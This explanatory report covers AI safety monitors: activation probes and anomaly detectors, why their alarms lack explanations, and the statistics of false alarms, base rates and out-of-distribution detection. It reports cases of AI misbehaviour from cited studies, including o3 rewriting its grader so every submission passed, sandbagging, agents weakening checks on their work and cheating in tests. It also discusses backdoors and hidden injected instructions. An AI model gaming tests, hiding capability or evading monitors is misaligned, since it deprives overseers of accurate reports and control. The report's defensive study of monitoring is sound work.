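# Safety monitors that flag an anomaly without being able to say what it is

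## What does it mean for a monitor to raise an alarm it cannot explain?

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system and raises an alarm when the system's inputs, outputs or internal workings depart from what its builders expect. Some monitors give a reason for the alarm, but others produce only a number, and people have to work out the cause. An alarm is unexplained when it signals something unusual and nobody yet knows the cause.

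Suppose a software company runs a million sessions a day with a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands for a user. In one session, an engineer asks the agent to fix a failing test in the billing service. The agent opens six files, changes eleven lines, runs the tests and reports that they pass. A colleague who reads the transcript finds nothing odd. But a monitor that reads the model's internal activity has given this session the highest anomaly score of the month, and nobody at the company knows why.

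The company is invented, but AI developers already work in roughly this way. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviews the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents after they end and sends suspicious cases to people. That system works from the agents' tool use and written reasoning, so reviewers have something to read. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller monitor, built at Reflection AI, that scores the model's internal state at every word or word fragment and raises an alarm as soon as the score gets too high. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for such monitors, notes that a model's internal states carry information that never appears in its output, so an ordinary transcript can have an extreme score.

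### Detection, identification and diagnosis

When a kitchen smoke alarm goes off, it shows that particles have reached its sensor. This is detection, which means noticing that something is unusual. Someone who walks in and sees that the toast is burning and the wiring is fine makes an identification, which means naming what kind of thing it is. Diagnosis means establishing the cause, and may come a day later, when the owner finds that the toaster's thermostat has failed.

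The company has only a detection for the billing session. An identification might be "the agent followed instructions that an outsider had hidden in a file". A diagnosis would include which file it was, how the instructions got there and why the agent acted on them.

Engineers in older fields make similar distinctions but use the terms differently, which causes confusion when AI researchers borrow them. In a draft handbook on spacecraft fault management, NASA (2012) defined failure detection as "Determining that something unexpected occurred" and used "fault identification" for working out the possible causes, which this report treats as part of diagnosis. In *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), identification means measuring a fault's size and how it changes over time. NASA's definition of detection is useful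 here because it mentions neither harm nor cause. In the same handbook, NASA asks designers to plan a safe mode that protects the spacecraft whatever has gone wrong, so engineers can respond before they have a diagnosis.

### Why build a monitor that gives no reason?

Nobody can list every way an AI system might fail, so a monitor that looks only for listed failures will miss others. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) observe that labelled examples of anomalies often do not exist, and that the few available rarely cover every kind. Designers therefore collect examples they believe are normal (a trusted set), build a statistical model of them, and treat whatever falls far outside it as an anomaly. In the review's notation, normal cases follow a probability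 density p⁺(x), and an anomaly is any case x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is some small cut-off. This definition depends only on how rare a case is under normal conditions, not on what caused it or whether it does any damage.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the appeal of such a monitor with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief could swap the diamond for a fake, tamper with the cameras, or do something nobody has thought of, and the cameras would still show a diamond. ARC proposes learning the normal reason why a diamond appears on camera and flagging any prediction that comes about for a different reason. This detector doesn't need a list of possible thefts, but without one it can't identify which kind of theft occurred.

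### From activations to an alarm

To produce its next word, a language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. A large model computes many thousands of activations per token, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the two numbers average 2 and 5 across many normal sessions, and are 8 and 13 in the billing session. The straight-line distance between those points is √(6² + 8²) = 10. A monitor could use this distance as its anomaly score, a measure of how far a case departs from a reference set.

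The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. At a threshold of 6, the billing session raises one. To choose a threshold, the company might test its monitor on 20 sessions it knows are bad and 1,000 it knows are harmless. If a threshold of 6 flags 15 of the bad sessions and 50 of the harmless ones, the true-positive rate is 75% and the false-positive rate is 5%. A threshold of 8 might flag only 5 of the harmless sessions (0.5%), but also only 9 of the bad ones (45%). The share of alarms that are real depends on both these rates and the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are bad.

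The monitor that Alfano and colleagues built caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a stretch of a session that holds one request, action or explanation. They had set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would raise an alarm. Under the same limit, a second language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The 5% limit applies to whole sessions rather than chunks, which matters because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if a harmless task gives a monitor ten independent chances to go off, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A monitor that checks every token gets thousands of chances per session, so a false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per token, chunk or session.

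Researchers often sum up a detector in a single figure that does not depend on any threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual procedure, which is to plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at various thresholds and take the area under the curve. This area, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

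AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ is the score of a harmless one. If three bad sessions score 9, 7 and 3, and four harmless ones score 8, 4, 2 and 1, there are twelve pairs of one bad and one harmless session. The bad session scores higher in nine of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. If six of 100 harmless sessions score higher than every bad session, and the other 94 score lower than every bad session, the AUROC is 0.94. But a company that will accept at most five false alarms per 100 harmless sessions has to set its threshold above the score of every bad session, so the monitor catches none of them.

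In one of Gao's experiments, an agent built on a small language model read a tool result that contained hostile instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC measured how well the monitor ranked single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applied to groups of ten. The 38 cases also fell just short of the 40 that Gao had set as the minimum for a reliable test. Gao found that activation monitors improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two other settings, so this result doesn't show that such monitors fail in general. It is still a good reason to ask for a monitor's detection rate at the threshold actually in use.

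### A high score is neither a probability nor a measure of severity

The billing session's score of 10 is a distance, not the likelihood that something is wrong. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) write in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that anomaly scores typically "lack an intrinsic statistical interpretation". They describe a partial remedy, which is to hold back n normal cases, score them, and count how many score at least as high as the new one. If k of them do, the new case's p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 held-back normal sessions, none of which reaches the billing session's score, the p-value is 1/1,000. If the billing session were just another normal session, a result this extreme would occur at most once in a thousand times.

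This guarantee requires that the new session and the reserve be interchangeable, as if all were drawn at random from the same source. A company whose engineers start new projects every week cannot count on that. Even where the guarantee holds, the p-value is not the probability that the session is harmless, though careful people sometimes read it that way. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) warns that most detectors' scores do not make clear how probable it is that a case is an anomaly. It then describes a score above 1.96, on its own scale, as leaving a probability of only 0.05 that the normal mechanism produced the case. But 0.05 is how often a normal case falls that far from the average in either direction. The probability that a case that far out is normal also depends on how many abnormal cases there are.

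Scores that run from 0 to 1 can also be misread as the probability of harm. Alfano and colleagues built a monitor that produces such a score, but they gave harmful and harmless chunks equal total weight in training. At best, then, a score of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance of harm if half of all chunks were harmful. Harmful chunks are much rarer than that in a company's ordinary coding traffic.

The anomaly score is even further from measuring severity. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to translate a 1980s payroll program written in a language that no earlier session has involved. The activations land far from anything in the trusted set and the score is 40, though nothing is wrong. The next day the agent changes one character in an access check, so that expired accounts keep working. The activations resemble those from thousands of routine edits, and the score is 2. ARC points out more generally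 that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers. Similar problems occur with images. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog whose fur resembles some cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than many cats are to one another. Li and colleagues note that a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other.

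### Three ways in which an alarm can lack an explanation

An alarm may carry no label at all. This is usual with a novelty detector, which has learnt what normal sessions look like and reports only how far a session is from them. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a detector that has learnt what cats look like. It could flag a dog, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm, or a cat of a new breed. Some writers call these an anomaly, an outlier and a novelty, respectively. The methods for finding them are essentially the same, so a high score does not show which one the detector has found. In the billing example, the company learns that the session was far from normal and has to start its investigation from there.

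An alarm may also carry the wrong label. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, and its builders name it after the property they had in mind, such as "deception" or "harmful request". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to a diagnostic technique that researchers used to find out what information a model's internal states contained. When people use a probe as an alarm, its name matters more because it guides what they do next. But the probe learns whatever separated its two sets of training examples, which may not be the property it is named after. Alfano and colleagues had another language model label their examples by working through a fixed series of policy questions, and they left a chunk unlabelled wherever the possible answers led to different verdicts. An alarm from their probe therefore means that the activations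 resemble those in passages the labelling model called harmful. That will usually coincide with harm, but the probe was not directly trained on the disputed cases at the boundary.

The label may also be correct while the cause stays unknown. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and its trigger is the input feature that sets it off. Suppose the company's supplier admits that the coding model contains a backdoor but does not know the trigger. "This model has a backdoor" is then true, but the company still cannot tell which of tomorrow's million sessions will activate it or what the agent will do when that happens. ARC expects it to be radically easier to recognise a triggered input when it arrives than to examine a model "at rest", with no such input available, and establish whether it has a backdoor or reconstruct the trigger.

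### What could have caused the alarm?

The billing session's score is compatible with at least five kinds of cause.

- The input was new but harmless. Perhaps the billing service uses a programming library that appears nowhere in the trusted set, or its comments are in Hungarian.
- The sensor was broken. *Undercurrent* describes how the software that serves large models processes pieces of many users' requests in a single pass. A bookkeeping error at that point could attach one session's activations to another session's record, and the alarm would then concern a session that nobody is looking at.
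- Something changed in the software around the model, such as the standing instructions that open every session or the format in which a tool returns its results. Ruff and colleagues give the equivalent from laboratory data, where recording devices from a different manufacturer shift what counts as normal.
- A person was misusing the agent. The engineer's account might be in someone else's hands, or an outsider might have hidden instructions in one of the six files.
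- The model itself misbehaved. It may have pursued something other than the task while writing a transcript that looks fine, or the session may have contained the trigger of a backdoor.

An alarm can have more than one cause. A software update might raise every score a little and push a session with a real intruder over the threshold, and an investigator who found the update first could easily stop there and miss the intruder. Innocent causes also need attention. A broken sensor harms nobody directly, but until someone repairs it, the lack of alarms from the other 999,999 sessions is no evidence that they were safe.

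## How much is an unexplained alarm worth?

The company can estimate how likely the billing session is to be harmful before anyone investigates it. Suppose that on a typical day ten of its million sessions are harmful, meaning that a person is misusing the agent or the model is misbehaving. Unfamiliar inputs, broken sensors and software changes count as harmless. Suppose the company has tuned its monitor to raise an alarm in 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. It would then raise 9 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones, so about 0.09% of alarms would be correct.

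### Bayes' rule for an alarm

B stands for "the session is bad", A stands for "the monitor raises an alarm", and the vertical bar means "given that". P(B) is the base rate, P(A | B) is the true-positive rate, and P(A | not B) is the false-positive rate. The company wants to know P(B | A), the chance that a session is bad given that the monitor raised an alarm.

The chance that a session is bad and also raises an alarm equals P(B) × P(A | B). It also equals P(A) × P(B | A). Setting these equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

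P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B) / P(A)

Alarms come from both bad and harmless sessions, so P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B). With the company's numbers:

P(B | A) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0009

The rule is easier to use with odds, here the number of bad sessions for each harmless one. An alarm multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here it is 0.9/0.01 = 90. The odds were 1 to 99,999 before the alarm and are about 1 to 1,111 after it. The alarm is strong evidence, but the odds started so low that the session is still almost certainly harmless.

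Raising the threshold makes each alarm much more likely to be true. Suppose a stricter setting catches 50% of bad sessions but flags only 0.01% of harmless ones. The company now gets 5 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, so about 5% of alarms are true, but it misses five bad sessions a day instead of one.

Context can further raise the chance that an alarm is right, even if nobody knows the cause. Suppose 10,000 of the day's sessions touch the billing service, and these include five of the ten bad sessions because the service handles money. At the stricter setting, the monitor would raise 2.5 true alarms and one false alarm a day in this group, so an alarm there would be right about 71% of the time.

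These figures describe an average alarm, but the billing session had the highest score of the month. Its score makes it more suspicious only if bad sessions are more common among extreme scores than among other alarms. If translations of old payroll programs produce most of the extreme scores, a very high score could be weaker evidence than a moderate one.

### Does a second detector help?

Suppose the company runs a second detector on the 105 sessions that the stricter setting flags each day. This detector also catches 90% of bad sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it will flag an average of 4.5 of the 5 bad sessions and one of the 100 harmless ones. About 82% of the sessions that both detectors flag will then be bad.

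But independence is a strong assumption. If both detectors learnt what is normal from the same trusted set, an old payroll program will set off both. If half of the first detector's false alarms also trip the second, the company has 4.5 bad sessions and 50 harmless ones that set off both detectors, so only about 8% of the sessions flagged twice are bad.

An ordinary test of the second detector would not reveal this problem, because the detector flags about 10,000 harmless sessions a day and the 50 it shares with the first detector barely affect that total. The company would have to measure the second detector's false-positive rate on harmless sessions that the first had already flagged, where the rate is 50% rather than 1%. The company could also choose detectors that rely on different evidence. An activation monitor and a log of the servers the agent contacted are less likely to fail together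 than two activation monitors.

### False alarms in computer security

Computer security specialists faced this problem long before coding agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, one security officer and a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would account for 0.002% of the records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false.

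Axelsson then varied the two error rates. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowered the share of alarms that were true only from 66% to 58%. But raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000, or about 100 false alarms a day, lowered that share to around 2%, even with perfect detection. Beznosov (2012), in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, quotes the practical advice Axelsson drew from this, to compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. By that standard the company's stricter setting looks much less impressive, because its false-positive rate of 0.01% means 20 false alarms for every bad session caught.

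Axelsson assumed the site and its two daily intrusions, and acknowledged that these assumptions might suit anomaly detectors less well than detectors that look for known attacks. An intruder using a stolen account may behave oddly across many events, which gives an anomaly detector more than one chance to detect the intrusion. The company could combine evidence from all of an account's sessions, provided it also counts the extra chances for a false alarm.

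Figures from actual alerts look similar. *When the whole company adopts AI* (2026), by the security firm Intezer, classifies the alerts that AI agents set off in the firm's data as 94.1% noise, 5.8% genuine risks and 0.02% real attacks. The share of alerts that were right is therefore 0.02% if only real attacks count, or nearly 6% if weaknesses that nobody has yet attacked also count. A company that has not defined a true alarm in advance can make the same monitor look useless or fairly good.

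### AI auditors reading agents' logs

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that reads text instead of activations. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as auditors of other models' logs. Two more models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. The first dataset came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose human reviewers had labelled logs of agents working on its benchmarks. The second covered risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

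With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score on its task. Every auditor caught one blatant case, in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that every submission passed. The best auditors also caught around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Researchers typically produce sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing that instruction out of its written reasoning, so the 80% rate may not hold for a model that sandbags without being told to.

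Hall and Thompson concluded that trying harder to catch every real problem left them with more false alarms to sift through. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives the result at scale as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An alarm would then be right 40% of the time, far more often than with any single detector the company runs across all its sessions.

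Most of that advantage would come from the base rate. An auditor that catches 98% of bad logs and flags 5% of harmless ones would raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct ones if about one log in 30 were bad. If the same auditor checked the company's million daily sessions, ten of them bad, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day, and only 0.02% of its alarms would be correct.

Hall and Thompson judged the auditors unfit for settings where people must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of this kind can correct for false alarms without finding out which ones they are. If f is the share of logs that an auditor flags, the share that are bad is:

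P(B) = (f − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If an auditor catches 98% of bad logs, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8% of all logs, then about 3.2% of the logs are bad. This way of correcting for the auditor's errors fails when bad cases are very rare. The company's ten bad sessions would raise the flagged share from 5% to about 5.0009%, and nobody knows a false-positive rate precisely enough to notice the difference.

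### When is an alarm worth acting on?

An alarm that is nearly always wrong can still be worth acting on if acting is cheap. Let p be the probability of harm, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid if the harm is real. Acting costs C for certain and saves p × L on average, so it pays when p × L > C. In other words, the company should act when

p > C / L

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and costs $20, and stopping a bad session avoids a loss of $50,000. The company should review any session whose chance of being bad exceeds 0.04%. Alarms at the looser setting are right 0.09% of the time, so they seem worth reviewing. Reviewing all 10,009 of them would cost about $200,000 a day and avoid $450,000 in losses.

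The stricter setting avoids $250,000 in losses for only $2,100 in reviews. The looser setting adds about 9,900 reviews and catches four more bad sessions. Only 0.04% of these extra alarms are right, so the company roughly breaks even on them. The company would also need about 210 full-time reviewers instead of three, and people tend to stop taking alarms seriously when nearly all of them are false.

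The calculation assumes that a reviewer recognises every bad session, which is doubtful when the alarm has no explanation. A colleague has already read the billing transcript and found nothing odd. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad sessions, reviewing a bad session saves $25,000 on average, and the break-even probability rises to 0.08%, so the extra alarms lose money.

### What does a diagnosis add?

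A holding action is a step that limits harm whatever the cause, such as pausing a task or removing access. Unlike a review, it can work even if nobody finds anything. Suppose an alarm leaves a 5% chance that the company's model is compromised, perhaps by a backdoor. Ignoring a compromised model would cost $100,000, and pausing the agent costs $2,000 whatever the cause.

If the company carries on, it loses 5 on average (5% of 100). If it pauses, it loses 2. If it knew immediately and for free whether the model was compromised, it would pause only when it was, and would lose 0.1 on average (5% of 2). Perfect knowledge would save 4.9 compared with carrying on. Pausing in response to the unexplained alarm saves 3 of that 4.9 without a diagnosis. A perfect diagnosis would save the other 1.9.

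The alarm can be credited with these savings only if the company would have carried on without it. Under the decision rule, pausing is worthwhile once the chance of compromise exceeds 2/100, or 2%. An alarm that raises the chance from 0.1% to 5% has value because it changes the decision, but one that raises it only to 1% is worth nothing for this choice.

Now suppose the agent also keeps the company's payments running, so that a pause costs 20. Carrying on still costs 5 on average, which now makes it the better choice. The company will do what it would have done without the alarm, so the alarm is worthless unless someone can diagnose it. A perfect diagnosis would cut the average loss from 5 to 1.

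| Cost of a pause | Average loss if the company carries on | Average loss if it pauses | Average loss with perfect knowledge | Saved by the alarm alone | Added by a perfect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.75 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The diagnosis is worth most in the middle row, where carrying on and pausing look equally bad to the company.

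Real investigations are sometimes wrong, which quickly reduces their value. Suppose a pause costs 20 and an investigation gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the model is compromised. It will find a compromise 14% of the time, and about a third of those findings will be correct. That is above the break-even probability of 20%, so the company should pause whenever the investigation finds a compromise. Its average loss is then 3.3, with 2.8 from pauses and 0.5 from missed compromises. The investigation saves 1.7, which is the most the company should pay for it and less than half of what a perfect investigation would save.

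A holding action can become expensive while an investigation goes on. If a pause costs 2 per day, then after two and a half days it has cost 5, as much as the average loss from carrying on. A company that expects a diagnosis to take weeks needs a cheaper holding action, such as letting the agent read files but not change them. If that costs 2 in total and avoids 60 of the 100, the average loss is 2 plus 5% of the remaining 40, or 4. This saves 1 compared with carrying on, so the alarm regains some value without a diagnosis, even where a full pause costs 20.

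How much pausing the agent helps also depends on the cause of the alarm. Pausing does little against an intruder who has the engineer's password and can log in to the billing service directly. The company should therefore set L to the average loss that pausing would avoid across the plausible causes, which may be much less than the whole loss.

### What if nobody knows the base rate?

This arithmetic depends on a base rate, and nobody has a reliable one for the most serious failures. If the company has never caught its model secretly working against it, it cannot count how often that happens. Any base rate it puts into Bayes' rule is therefore partly a guess, even though the result can look precise.

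Researchers have begun to measure how often more common kinds of misbehaviour occur. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to check 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for behaviours including monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission. The model flagged severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset, but in 0.0% of sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A base rate from one group of users may therefore be badly wrong for another.

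Both figures also come from a fallible judge. Zhang designed the procedure to avoid false positives in severe cases, but a judge that wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions would produce about half of the 1.9%. A rate of 0.0% also doesn't rule out rare events. Even if none of the 3,671 Transluce sessions contained a severe case, the true rate could still be as high as 0.08% at the 95% confidence level, which would be about 800 sessions a day in the company's traffic.

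The base rate can also change suddenly if the company switches models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If an auditor caught 98% of cheating and flagged 5% of honest work, about 14% of its flags would be correct with the first model and 97% with the second. Cheating rates in ordinary work may differ from those in the tests.

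The true-positive rate is uncertain too, because the company can measure it only on the kinds of bad session it has thought to test. The false-positive rate is much easier to measure because nearly all sessions are harmless, so it is close to the share of all sessions that raise an alarm. If that rate is 1%, an alarm multiplies the odds that a session is bad by at most 100, and it reaches 100 only if the detector catches every bad session. If the detector cannot pick up the failure in question, bad sessions raise alarms no more often than harmless ones, and an alarm leaves the odds unchanged.

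The company can still make decisions using ranges. Suppose its experts put the chance that the model is compromised, before any alarm, somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. They then get an alarm that multiplies the odds by 50. The chance afterwards lies between about 0.5% and 34%. This is a very wide range, but it settles some questions:

- Removing the agent's access to live systems costs 0.2 and would avoid 80 of the 100, so it pays above 0.25%. The whole range is higher than that, and the company should do it.
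- Withdrawing the product for a month costs 40 and would avoid the full 100, so it pays only above 40%. The whole range is lower than that, and the company should not do it on this evidence.
- Pausing the agent for a day costs 2, and if it would avoid the full 100, it pays above 2%. The range extends to both sides of that figure, so the experts' disagreement matters.

The order of the steps also matters, because once the agent has lost access to live systems, a pause can avoid only the remaining 20 and is worthwhile only above 10%.

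If the company is choosing only between pausing and carrying on, it can ask what base rate would justify a pause. An alarm that multiplies the odds of compromise by 50 raises the chance above 2% if that chance was at least about 1 in 2,450 beforehand. The experts then need to agree only on whether the base rate is above or below that figure.

If they can't agree even on that, they can compare the worst mistake each choice could lead to. At the bottom of their range, carrying on has an expected loss of 0.5, which is 1.5 less than pausing. At the top, carrying on has an expected loss of about 34, which is 32 more than pausing. Someone who wants to avoid the larger mistake will pause. But this method depends heavily on the top of the range, so anyone can justify almost any precaution by naming a high enough figure. Whoever proposes the upper limit should have to defend it with evidence, such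 as how often similar models have turned out to be compromised or how easily an outsider could have altered this one.

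## Can a detector tell that an input is unlike anything seen in training?

One innocent explanation for the billing session's score is that its input was new. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for inputs that come from a different source of data than the training examples. If someone shows a teapot to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, an OOD detector is supposed to flag it so that the software can decline to answer. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes detection from OOD generalisation, which means answering correctly even though the input is unfamiliar. If an agent handles Hungarian comments well, for example, there is no need to flag them.

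### Four ways to score an unfamiliar input

Two common scores use a classifier's outputs. For each class c the classifier computes a number z_c, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a low value counts as a sign that the input is new. Suppose a classifier sorts coding requests into bug fixes, new features and documentation, and gives one request logits of 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the maximum softmax probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.98. The energy score uses the same logits differently:

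E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The first request's energy is −log 152.1, or about −5.0, and higher values are more suspicious. A second request with logits of 1, −3 and −4 also has a maximum softmax probability of 0.98, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But its energy is higher, at −1.0, so it is less familiar by this score.

The Mahalanobis distance works on features, which are activations from a late layer of the network. It measures how far a case lies from the average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together:

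d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In this formula, μ is the average of the normal cases and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and the covariance between each pair. The billing session had activations of 8 and 13, against averages of 2 and 5. Suppose the two activations have variances of 9 and 16 and a covariance of 6, which means they tend to rise together.

- The difference from the average is (6, 8).
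- The determinant of Σ is 9 × 16 − 6 × 6 = 108, so Σ⁻¹ has 16/108 and 9/108 on its diagonal and −6/108 in the other two places.
- The squared distance is (16 × 6² − 2 × 6 × 6 × 8 + 9 × 8²)/108 = 576/108 = 5.33.
- The distance is therefore about 2.3.

A session with activations of 8 and −3 also has a straight-line distance of 10 from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4, because one activation rose while the other fell. With a classifier, researchers usually measure the distance to the average of each class and keep the smallest. They also apply Mahalanobis distance to activations that reflect how a model reached its answer, to look for unusual reasons.

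The fourth score is the input's likelihood under a generative model, a model trained to assign a probability or density p(x) to whole inputs. If the generative model is a single bell curve in several dimensions, ranking inputs by low likelihood is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance. For text, a language model gives the probability of each token given the earlier ones, and researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability. If the model gave every actual token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4.

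### A new style or a new kind of thing

In a covariate shift, the input's style is new but the right answer is still one of the model's classes. Li and colleagues give the examples of typed characters replacing handwritten ones and cartoons replacing photographs. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to none of those classes, as with the teapot, so the model has no correct answer to give. Semantic shifts can be near or far. For a model trained only to recognize cats and trucks, a dog is a near case and a page of sheet music is a far one.

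These differences affect what a company should want from a detector. Engineers deliberately build models whose predictions stay the same when only the style changes, so those predictions are a poor way to detect a change of style. A semantic shift threatens the accuracy of the output more, and it is hardest to detect when the new inputs closely resemble the training data.

### Why unusual features and low confidence are poor signs of a new input

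Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the training features, while the softmax and energy scores measure how strongly the classifier favours the labels it was trained on. Training a classifier to separate known classes does not require it to learn how to identify inputs from elsewhere.

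In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles also separate dogs from vehicles, so the network represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

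They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using three other image collections as the new data. To find out how well a detector could do with these features, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled examples of both the normal and the new images, an advantage no real detector would have. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. This slightly overstates the result, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a more flexible one might do better, though it too would need examples of the new images.

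The features also contain much information that is irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues used their knowledge of the new images to keep only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But these directions did not transfer between collections of new images. In one network, the 32 directions that helped to detect one collection made the detector significantly worse on the other two. A company would therefore need to know what kind of new input to expect before it could choose which directions to keep.

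A classifier's confidence was also a poor guide to whether an image was new. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give even though the photograph is normal. Confidence scores separated these photographs from new images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also confident about many new images, such as close-ups of striped surfaces. Across 14 models and the three new collections, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of new ones.

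Li and colleagues found something similar with text when they tested a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs drawn from image captions. A detector threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted at least 95% of the new ones, so the detector did no better than chance at that threshold. But the caption pairs take the same three labels as the training data and differ mainly in style, so failing to flag them does no harm if the model still judges them correctly.

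### Could better training or a better model fix this?

One remedy, called outlier exposure, is to show the model sample outliers during training. The model learns to give its usual answers on normal data and to spread its probability evenly over all classes on the outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) cite evidence that networks trained on arbitrary outliers also detect kinds they have not seen, so they used photographs of food as the sample outliers for detecting quite different images.

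Li and colleagues confirmed part of this. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the sample outliers. It also cut the model's accuracy on familiar objects in a new style by more than 10%. In another experiment, they gave a model an extra class for "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as training examples. The model flagged bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the porcupines among its normal classes. Sample outliers are therefore useful when a company can roughly guess what new inputs to expect.

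Another approach is to train several models separately, as an ensemble. They should agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, so disagreement might reveal a new input. But the models are disagreeing about which known label to give, and training on more normal data reduces that disagreement even on new inputs. Li and colleagues used a statistical approximation to this kind of uncertainty and found that detection got worse as they added training data.

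Larger models help. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detecting new images. But for the largest network in their scaling tests, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect on the hardest collection. Some of the best results came from models whose earlier training included the collection that supplied the "new" images, so those images were new only to the final stage of training.

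Generative models look more promising because they estimate directly how probable an input is under normal conditions, but detection also depends on how probable the input is under the new conditions. Suppose normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the normal curve, but 2 is about 7.4 times as probable under the new curve as under the normal one, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. Judging which of the two is more likely to be new therefore requires some knowledge of the new data.

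A better model of the normal data can make detection worse. Li and colleagues took a well-fitted model of ImageNet features and distorted it step by step, until the Mahalanobis distance became the ordinary straight-line distance. The distorted model fitted the normal images less well but detected new ones better.

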